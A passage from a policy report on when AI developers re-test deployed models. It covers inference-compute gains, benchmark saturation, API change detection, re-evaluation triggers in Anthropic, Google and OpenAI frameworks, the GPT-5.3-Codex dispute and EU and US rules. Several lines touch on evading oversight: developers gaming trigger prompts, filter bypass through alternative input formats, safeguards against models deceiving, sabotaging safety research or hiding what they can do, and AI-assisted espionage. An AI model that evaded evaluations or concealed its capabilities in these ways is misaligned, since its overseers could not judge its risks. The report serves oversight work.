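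This evidence arrives after people already have the skill. It also favours users who boast, because careful criminals don't post their results on X. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy, which limits how closely a developer can look. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

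### More skill from the same weights

Gains that need no new weights are the easiest to overlook, since many companies tie their safety testing to new models. One cause of such gains is extra inference compute, and the best measurements of its effect come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026) reports the results of giving models far more computation than published tests usually allow.

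The study tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model did ten runs of every task. In half of the runs, it was told after each answer whether the answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. It could keep submitting new answers, and when its context filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued. The gains reported below are averages across all six models and both kinds of run.

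| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
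| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software are unsurprising, because the usual budgets there are already large. On HealthBench, however, about 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference, so a developer can't predict from the size of the extra budget which skills will improve. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. The researchers used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two extra problems solved, and it varied a lot from model to model.

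The cybersecurity results matter most for safety. McFadyen and colleagues reused data from 71 hacking challenges that the institute had given to ten models, including some outside the main group. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A register entry can therefore accurately say that a model fails an attack at 50 million tokens, but saying that it cannot do the attack would be a guess, since someone with more money to spend on tokens might get it to succeed.

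Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder problems and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving. Running the same low-budget test on every version keeps the comparison fair, but it may show only a modest improvement when the gap at a large budget has become much wider. Running a few of the tasks at ten times the normal budget would help reveal that gap.

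These gains depend on someone being able to recognise a right answer. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, however many wrong ones came before it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. An attacker who can run an exploit gets the same feedback by seeing whether it works.

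All the main results come from one simple scaffold, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. McFadyen and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound, and with a better scaffold the flat results for HealthBench or software might rise.

A customer can get a similar jump by changing a setting. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects published scores for 34 models, including GPT-5.4 at two levels of inference compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% at the standard level and 92.0% at the highest, which halved its wrong answers with the same weights. Its coding score is 77.2% at both levels. The extra compute may have helped with science but not coding, or the same published score may have been entered in both rows. Amin did not run the tests, so the two science scores may also reflect differences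 other than compute.

Either way, a developer that makes the higher setting the default has given most of its users a better model. A developer that cuts its prices by 90% has in effect done so too, because users can now buy ten times the computation for the same money. The log should therefore include price changes.

Scaffolds built by others are harder to track because the developer has nothing to log. The group that used Claude Code for espionage built its own framework, and within a year free software could do much of the same work. A developer can't stop this, but it can watch for the best published scaffolds and periodically run its small tests in them, including on model versions it hasn't changed for months.

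### Why the tests wear out

A fixed test can reveal a gain only while the model still fails part of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more trouble with this than most evaluators. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

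At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If a developer builds a test from tasks four times longer than its model can now manage, new models will solve half of them about seven months later. A small test that the developer wrote at launch may be useless within a year.

METR's older tasks had already reached this point in the spring. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, compared with about five hours for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Too few of the tasks were hard enough to show whether the new model was barely better or more than ten times better.

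When models succeed at nearly every task in a test, the analyst's choices also affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the individual horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

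So the general trend is more reliable than any one model's figure, but a decision about re-testing concerns one model. It is better to compare that model's success on each task with the baseline version's, without converting the results into hours, because an error about how long people take doesn't change which tasks a model solved.

Replacing tests that are no longer useful is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

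Some skills are also hard to score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is reassuring that current models did poorly, but staff had to read the proposals to find out. Nobody will do that for every minor update, so a gain in judgement or planning could go unnoticed for longer than a gain in coding.

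### What an outsider can check

A developer can at least look up which version it tested, but a customer, journalist or regulator usually has to rely on what the company publishes. Abraham and Bucknall checked how much nine developers and seven hosts publish. The developers sell access to their own models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure, serve other companies' models. The scorecard has 29 questions about matters such as version names, release notes, how models retire, and whether published safety results can be traced to a version, plus four that apply only to hosts.

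The developers averaged 44.4% of the available points. Meta scored lowest, at 21.6%, and Cohere highest, at 62.9%, just ahead of OpenAI. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria.

The low average is mainly due to the difficulty of connecting published safety figures to what users get, rather than a lack of safety testing. Seven of the nine developers publish safety figures, and six document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. Eight publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses.

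Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall count even this as partial, because some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest from several internal versions. Reporting the highest result is sensible if the aim is to avoid underestimating a model, but some of the figures then don't describe the released version. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 is more typical. It refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which of the dated versions that programmers use, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", OpenAI tested. No developer gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in the safety document.

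One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody independently scored the companies a second time, so small differences in rank mean little. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each one. The study used only public evidence, so a company with a low score might still keep excellent internal records, and the results do not show that any developer served a model it had not tested.

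Better disclosure is feasible, since some hosts already disclose some of this information. Replicate labels each deployed model with a content hash, a code calculated from the model's files, so a tester who notes the code can later request the identical version. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. But neither disclosure would reveal that a host had loosened a filter in front of the model.

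Outsiders can detect some changes without the company's help. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to a single token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them, though that share depends on how many of the tracked services ran such models. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details.

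Many services don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by using prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters how often each appears. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest that needs only the model's output. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same fixed prompts for every service, so testers don't have to find new ones after each change. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service with a genuine copy of the model run on the tester's own machine, so their test can't be used on a closed model.

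All four methods can show that a model changed, but not which skill changed or whether any did. Compressing a model to save money may produce the same result as teaching it protein design. An outsider who finds an unannounced change therefore has good grounds to ask the developer what it was, but not yet to accuse the developer of skipping a test.

The outsider's own skill test is stronger evidence. Suppose a customer runs 50 tasks at launch and again six months later, and finds that the model now does something its safety document ruled out. Re-testing was then due, whatever caused the gain. A public log would help establish when the developer should have known. The customer needs the launch run for comparison, and should save the prompts, settings, version name and full answers.

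The terms of service may restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict it or have broader clauses on competing products that might cover it. A business customer can ask for permission to benchmark and notice of changes in its contract, but a journalist usually can't.

### A routine for every version

For each change, the log needs to hold:

- the date, the part that changed, and the exact version before and after;
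- the products and customers that will get it;
- the default and maximum computation per answer, the context length and the price;
- the purpose of the change and the register rows it might affect;
- the last version that had a full safety assessment, and every change since.

That last item prevents a long series of small updates from each being judged harmless on its own. The components to cover are roughly those for which Abraham and Bucknall want disclosure rules, whether or not any law requires it.

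The tests follow from the register. For the four illustrative assumptions in the earlier table, a reasonable set would be:

| Small test on every version | What a change could mean | Who reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| Make 20 dense documents from scratch and edit 20 photographed ones | Forgeries have become more convincing | Head of image products |
| Send the same harmful requests in every format the product accepts | Some requests now bypass the filter | Head of safeguards |
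| Answer short questions on protein design and laboratory faults | A gap in biological skill has narrowed | Head of biology testing |
| Attempt a long simulated attack, scored step by step, at the normal budget and at ten times that | The model gets further before it fails | Head of cyber testing |

The developer needs to replace tasks when scores approach the maximum, and to run both the old and new tasks on at least one version of the model so that scores from before and after the change can be compared. It also needs to keep some tasks away from the people who train the model.

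One person outside the product teams should read all the results together each time, alongside the log. A slightly higher biology score and a longer context window may each look unimportant to the team responsible. The same person should receive reports from the abuse team and outside researchers, because a complaint about one convincing fake invoice means more to someone who has just seen the document score rise.

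## Choosing a trigger: compute, capability, calendar or component

Someone who reads the change log and the small test results together will sometimes find a gain that looks worrying. They may then have to persuade colleagues to spend weeks on a full assessment, with a launch date approaching and only a few benchmark points as evidence. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to test, report or restrict, so part of that argument is already settled.

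A developer can base a re-evaluation trigger on added training compute, a measured change in capability, elapsed time, or a change to a component of the product. Company frameworks have mostly used the first three. Component triggers are still largely a proposal from researchers.

### Compute triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), its first set of rules for catastrophic risks, committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is the amount of computation it would have taken to make the same progress without better methods. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

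Developers cannot measure effective compute directly, so they have to infer it from a model's results. Anthropic first suggested using how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that the old model would have gained from K times the training compute. The company planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

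The 2023 policy also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests would flag it at 100. A model that passes at 99 can be scaled up fourfold, to 396, before the next test is due, which is a third below the danger point. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

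A compute trigger suits a large new training run because the developer knows roughly how much computation the run will use, so it can book testers in advance. More training also tends to improve many skills together, which matters most when causing harm takes many steps.

It works much less well for a model that is already deployed. Connecting a model to a tool that runs code uses no training computation, and neither does letting it think for longer. A new modality, such as speech or image editing, may take some training, but a measure based on coding and science questions would hardly change. Averaging also hides narrow gains. If one of ten equally weighted datasets improves by 50 points and the rest stay the same, the average rises by five.

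Anthropic knew that a compute trigger would miss some gains, so the 2023 policy also required tests every three months to pick up improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy. Its latest tests had finished three days late, according to the web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Tests in one area had also not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

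Under the revised rule, Anthropic ran a full assessment if a model had gained fourfold in effective compute, as measured by tests in risky fields, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no measure of how much those methods added. Otherwise the policy required no further testing, though the executive in charge of it could still order an assessment. A released model that gained a code tool in its first month might therefore have waited five more months for a full assessment. Anthropic replaced these rules in February 2026.

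### Google's two-part capability test

A capability trigger prompts re-evaluation when the model's capabilities change, whatever the cause. The clearest company example is the four-step process in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published 17 April 2026).

1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, Google runs a "critical capability assessment". This compares the model with Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done about it. The version that Google assesses becomes the baseline.
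2. When Google completes a round of post-training, it makes a lighter comparison between the new version and that baseline. It considers where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. The question is whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
3. Google then considers whether the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. To help decide, it may run short versions of its "early warning evaluations", including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the critical levels.
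4. If the answer to both questions is yes, the new version needs another critical capability assessment.

The second question makes this a good rule for narrow gains. In the earlier example, a model learns to judge photographs of laboratory work. That is a meaningful new capability, and it undermines any justification that assumes novices have nobody to show their failed cultures to, so the model needs a full assessment. A large improvement in poetry might also count as a meaningful new capability, but no reason for accepting the model's risk depends on it writing poetry badly, so the process stops there. Google can answer the second question reliably only if somebody has written those reasons down, which is what the risk-assumption register is for.

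Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. They serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer, but without a fixed number. If progress is fast, Google may adjust the thresholds or test more often. It may also update a threshold that a model has reached if the model still seems far from the critical level.

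The rule leaves a lot to Google's judgement. It doesn't quantify "meaningful" or "material", the short tests in the third step are optional, and the answer to the second question depends on what Google believes. General benchmarks may also miss a gain in a specialised skill such as protein design, so a reviewer who saw only those scores could answer "no" to the first question and never reach the second.

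The process also starts from a completed round of post-training, so it is unclear what would start it when Google adds a tool to a model without changing its weights. Google tries to address this in advance by testing with the scaffolds and inference compute that people are likely to use later, which works for additions that somebody foresaw. Loosening a filter would not meet the first condition, because it gives the model no new ability, even though it might invalidate the justification for releasing the model.

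Another weakness is what can count as a justification. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a rival has already released a similar model with few safeguards, Google can argue that its own adds little risk. That justification might still hold after a dangerous gain. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", but its 2026 policy allows arguments of this kind. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

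### Comparing with the baseline version

Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so gains from several small updates are counted together. Suppose a developer orders full tests whenever a score rises by more than 10%, and then releases six updates that each raise it by 8%. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, the trigger never goes off, even though the score has risen by 59% in total (1.08⁶ = 1.587). A model that solved 40% of a set of laboratory problems at launch would now solve about 63%.

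If the developer compares with the baseline instead, the second update triggers a full assessment, because two gains of 8% compound to 16.6%. The baseline then moves to that version, and the fourth and sixth updates trigger assessments too. Three full assessments in six updates may be more than the developer can run. The developer could openly raise the limit to 20%, which would cut the number to two and would still be better than keeping a stricter limit that never applies.

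Measurement error is another reason to use the baseline. On a test of 100 problems, chance alone can easily move the difference between two versions by seven points. The first update in the example adds about three points, so a reviewer could reasonably dismiss it as noise, along with most of the later updates. The total gain of 23 points is much too large to dismiss.

The baseline has to be a version that had the full assessment. If a developer moves it forward after every quick check, small gains will again go unnoticed. The limit also needs to apply separately to each skill that matters for a risk assumption, because an overall average would dilute a gain in any one skill, just as a broad measure of effective compute does.

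### Calendar triggers and Anthropic's Risk Reports

A calendar trigger needs no measurement and no judgement about what counts as a material change. It also covers changes the developer did not make, such as a better scaffold that someone else published. Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has kept to it by checking whether its reports appear on time.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic presents evidence of what it can do and how it behaves, describes the safeguards in place, and assesses the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. These scheduled reports do not accompany individual releases.

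At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that leading models can complete grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six (2 to the power 6/3.6). A report may describe the situation a month before it was published, so a reader waiting six months for the next one could be relying on information seven months old. Task length would have grown 3.8-fold in that time.

These figures are only a rough guide for a single deployed model, because METR's trend compares successive models from several companies. A released model with fixed weights does not improve at that rate, and may gain nothing for months if nobody changes its tools, scaffold or inference compute. But a single skill can also appear suddenly, and a six-monthly review would probably have come far too late for the fake receipts of March 2025. The trend is more useful for estimating how quickly a comparison with other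 available models goes out of date.

A new report also doesn't necessarily require new tests. Anthropic has to present its evaluations of each model, but the policy does not specify how recent they must be, and the company is expected to analyse similar models together. Several reports could presumably use the same results for an unchanged model. That would be reasonable if the model's tools and available scaffolds had not changed either, but someone has to check whether they have.

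Anthropic also publishes an analysis of a single model between scheduled reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks concern chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, and the automation of research and development. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose misalignment or research-automation risks well beyond those already analysed. It must publish that analysis within 30 days of the determination.

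Neither condition fits a narrow gain in a released model very well. Adding a tool to an existing model does not clearly count as deploying a more capable model, and a gain in one skill might not make a model "significantly more capable" overall. Cyberattacks are not among the risks listed in the condition. The baseline can also move in small steps, because a system card counts as a public analysis. A series of modest releases, each with its own card, might therefore never meet the condition, though the regular Risk Report would still have to cover all of them within six months.

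### Component triggers

A component trigger goes off when the developer changes part of the product, whether or not anyone has measured an effect. The developer knows about such a change before users get it, so this trigger can go off earlier than the others. But a company that edits a system prompt every week would set it off 52 times a year, mostly for edits to tone or formatting, and reviewers who see that many false alarms will probably stop reading them carefully.

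Abraham and Bucknall deal with this by attaching a different duty to each kind of change. Their proposal, written with EU law in mind, has three parts:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous ability the model did not have before | Re-evaluate the model in full |
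| Drift | A measurable change in behaviour across a large set of prompts, such as how reliably the model follows a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search sources, routing, tools, inference compute or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Matching the required response to the evidence limits the work involved. An edited system prompt needs only a log entry, unless it makes the model refuse much less often, in which case the capability trigger also applies. Including changes in refusals in that trigger improves on Google's rule because it can catch a loss of protection in a model that has gained no ability.

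But disclosure alone seems insufficient for some components. A developer that switches on code execution would have to log the change, but would have to re-evaluate the model only if someone then ran the benchmarks with the tool connected and found a shift. The proposal would be stronger if certain logged changes, such as a new tool, a new kind of input or a loosened filter, automatically triggered a short test.

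Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and accept that deciding which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much requires value judgements. They also expect companies to game the tests, because a company that knows which prompts decide whether it has to re-evaluate can keep the model's behaviour steady on those prompts while it changes elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use prompts the company has not seen, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal works best for models that a company hosts itself.

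Anthropic's policy contains something close to a component trigger for safeguards. Once the company describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Changes are usually reported in the next Risk Report, so the disclosure may come months after the safeguard changed. That is some use to a regulator reviewing the company's record but little use to a customer who relies on the safeguard today.

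### How the triggers handle different changes

The choice between triggers is easier to see with particular changes:

| What happens | Compute | Capability | Calendar | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger training run | Yes | Yes | Late | Yes |
| A code tool for unchanged weights | No | Only if someone tests with the tool | Late | Yes |
| Six updates that each raise a score by 8% | Probably not | Yes, against the baseline | Late | Yes, as six small entries |
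| A better scaffold published by outsiders | No | Only if someone tests with it | Late, and only if testers use it | No |
| A looser filter | No | Only if refusals count | Late | Yes |

The capability trigger is closest to what matters, but in most rows it depends on someone deciding to run a test. The other triggers can determine when to test. A component change can trigger a short test, and the developer can compare the result with the baseline to decide whether to run the expensive ones. Scheduled tests then catch changes that nobody logged, including other people's scaffolds. A compute trigger adds little for a model that is already deployed, though it still helps in planning tests of its successor.

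Short tests miss things, so a developer that relies on them to decide when to run longer ones will sometimes stop testing too early. For the most severe harms, it makes sense for certain component changes to lead directly to a full test of the affected pathway.

### How company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the criteria directly concern re-evaluation: whether the company commits to a testing frequency, and whether it explains how it accounts for gains after training, for instance from fine-tuning or better scaffolds.

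| Company | Testing frequency | Gains after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 50% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon, xAI, Cohere | 0% | 0% |

Microsoft received marks for committing to re-evaluate models at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and tools had added. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. No company scored above 50% on gains after training, and seven scored 10% or less.

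The grades are now partly out of date. Anthropic has since dropped the rule that earned it full marks, which combined a fourfold increase in effective compute with a six-month limit. Google's low mark predates its April 2026 framework. The study also assessed what companies had published rather than what they did. OpenAI scored zero for testing frequency, although its system cards describe extensive tests of new releases.

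A high score for frequency also doesn't prove that a trigger is good. Rules score well on this criterion for using fixed intervals and compute steps, and Naver's rule meets it even though it can leave a new tool untested for up to three months. Google's two-part test has no fixed interval, but it suits narrow gains better than most of the rules that scored higher.

More worryingly, Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% on committing to look for risks it has not already listed, including changes to the risk within a familiar field. Their example is a longer context window that lets a model do better on tasks it has not seen before. A trigger based on known dangers can work as intended and still miss a gain that opens a new pathway to harm.

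### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Some triggers require two conditions at once, and a dispute in February 2026 showed what can go wrong with them. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore a new California law that requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

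Nolan (2026) reports both readings in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. According to the Midas Project, a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy.

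OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. That criticism seems fair whichever reading is right. If a company first explains a condition in the same document where it reports that its model doesn't meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company interpreted the condition to fit a decision it had already made.

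The parties also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete any of the company's long attack scenarios. The model often found a plausible way in but failed to keep its reasoning coherent over several stages or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. On short, separate tasks, it scored 86% in network security, 72% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% in evading detection.

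OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains evidence on the other side. OpenAI says the model can take on long-running tasks and summarise its earlier work to make coherent progress over long stretches. The model was also the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests, one of which involves carrying out a complete operation in a simulated network. These results don't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, partly because OpenAI had no agreed measure of it.

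OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two conditions. It treated the model as having High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, although it had no definitive evidence. For autonomy, it relied on tests in which the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, even its own reading of the rule would probably have required the extra safeguards.

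Requiring two conditions also makes a trigger less sensitive. If tests detect each ability 80% of the time when it is present, and their errors are independent, a rule that requires both will go off only 64% of the time when both are present. That may be acceptable if the harm requires both abilities. But then, before it has a model to release, the developer has to write down how it will measure each ability and what it will do if a measurement is inconclusive. Google needs to do the same for its two-part test.

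The release also shows how small a decisive gain can be. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The two models scored the same on professional-level hacking challenges, and Irregular also considered them broadly similar. A model just below a threshold therefore needs closer attention after a minor update than one far below it, and a rule that ignores gains under 10% would have missed this one.

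### Fraud and forgery mostly fall outside

Nearly all of these triggers protect against catastrophe. Google limits its framework to severe risks from weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research, and leaves other harms to its general responsibility practices. Anthropic likewise leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI, according to Stelling and colleagues, counts harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Smaller harms, such as fraud with fake $50 receipts, would not reach that threshold unless they occurred billions of times.

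Under most frameworks, therefore, voice-cloning scams that empty families' savings don't trigger re-evaluation, however many families are affected. Meta's framework is a partial exception. Stelling and colleagues quote it as listing widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes to prevent. That could eventually cover voice cloning, but only once the damage is widespread.

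Leaving these harms out of a catastrophe framework is defensible, because a company that ran month-long trials for every kind of fraud would have less time to test for pandemic risks. A component trigger would work well for ordinary crime, since the gains behind forged documents and cloned voices arrived as new features that somebody had to switch on. The developer could spend a day or two testing for the obvious frauds whenever a product gains a new kind of input or output, or lets users edit something new. Repeating the test after major upgrades to those features would also catch gains in quality.

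## When the law requires a new assessment

Companies can't rewrite a law the way they can rewrite their own triggers, as Anthropic did when it dropped its fourfold compute rule. A regulator or court may also disagree with a company about whether a change was large enough to require a new assessment.

The European Union has the most detailed rules on changes to a released model. Most of them are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The main American rules are in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). US medical device law, which handles software updates differently, is a useful comparison.

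| Rules | Whom they bind | Which change sets off the duty | What has to happen, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Full assessment and updated Model Report, before launch if the change is deliberate |
| EU one-third guideline | Outside firms that retrain someone else's model | Training compute above about a third of the original model's | The firm takes on a provider's duties; for a model with systemic risk, it notifies the Commission within two weeks |
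| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release of a "substantially modified version" | Public transparency report, at or before release |
| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | The same | The same, from 1 January 2027 |
| US medical device law | Device makers | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and is not in an approved plan | New application to the regulator, before release |

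### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) falls into this category. Providers must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, but the Act doesn't specify which changes require a new assessment.

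The Code's answer to that question applies to companies that sign it, and signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act itself. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission (2025) warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information.

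Before release, a signatory gives the EU AI Office a Model Report. The report has to justify accepting the model's risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second item is very close to the "what would void it" column of a risk-assumption register. The signatory must then update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

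- One of the conditions that the signatory listed has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its setup lets it do) have changed materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
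- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have greatly improved.

The second example covers gains that need no new weights, which most companies' triggers handle badly. Under the fourth, an incident at one company could give its competitors a reason to act. After the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, for example, any signatory with a similar coding agent would have had to consider whether its own justification still held. The fifth could cover the UK AI Security Institute's findings on inference compute, so a company that had stopped its hacking tests early might have to reconsider.

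The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it has to complete the full assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If it learns of grounds for reassessment that it didn't create, such as someone else's scaffold, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them. It then has five business days after approving the updated report to give the AI Office access to it. The Office may allow 15 more business days if it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report with its justification.

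A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. One of the three exceptions applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, so giving the model a new tool would rule out this exception even if every benchmark score stayed the same. Another applies if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month.

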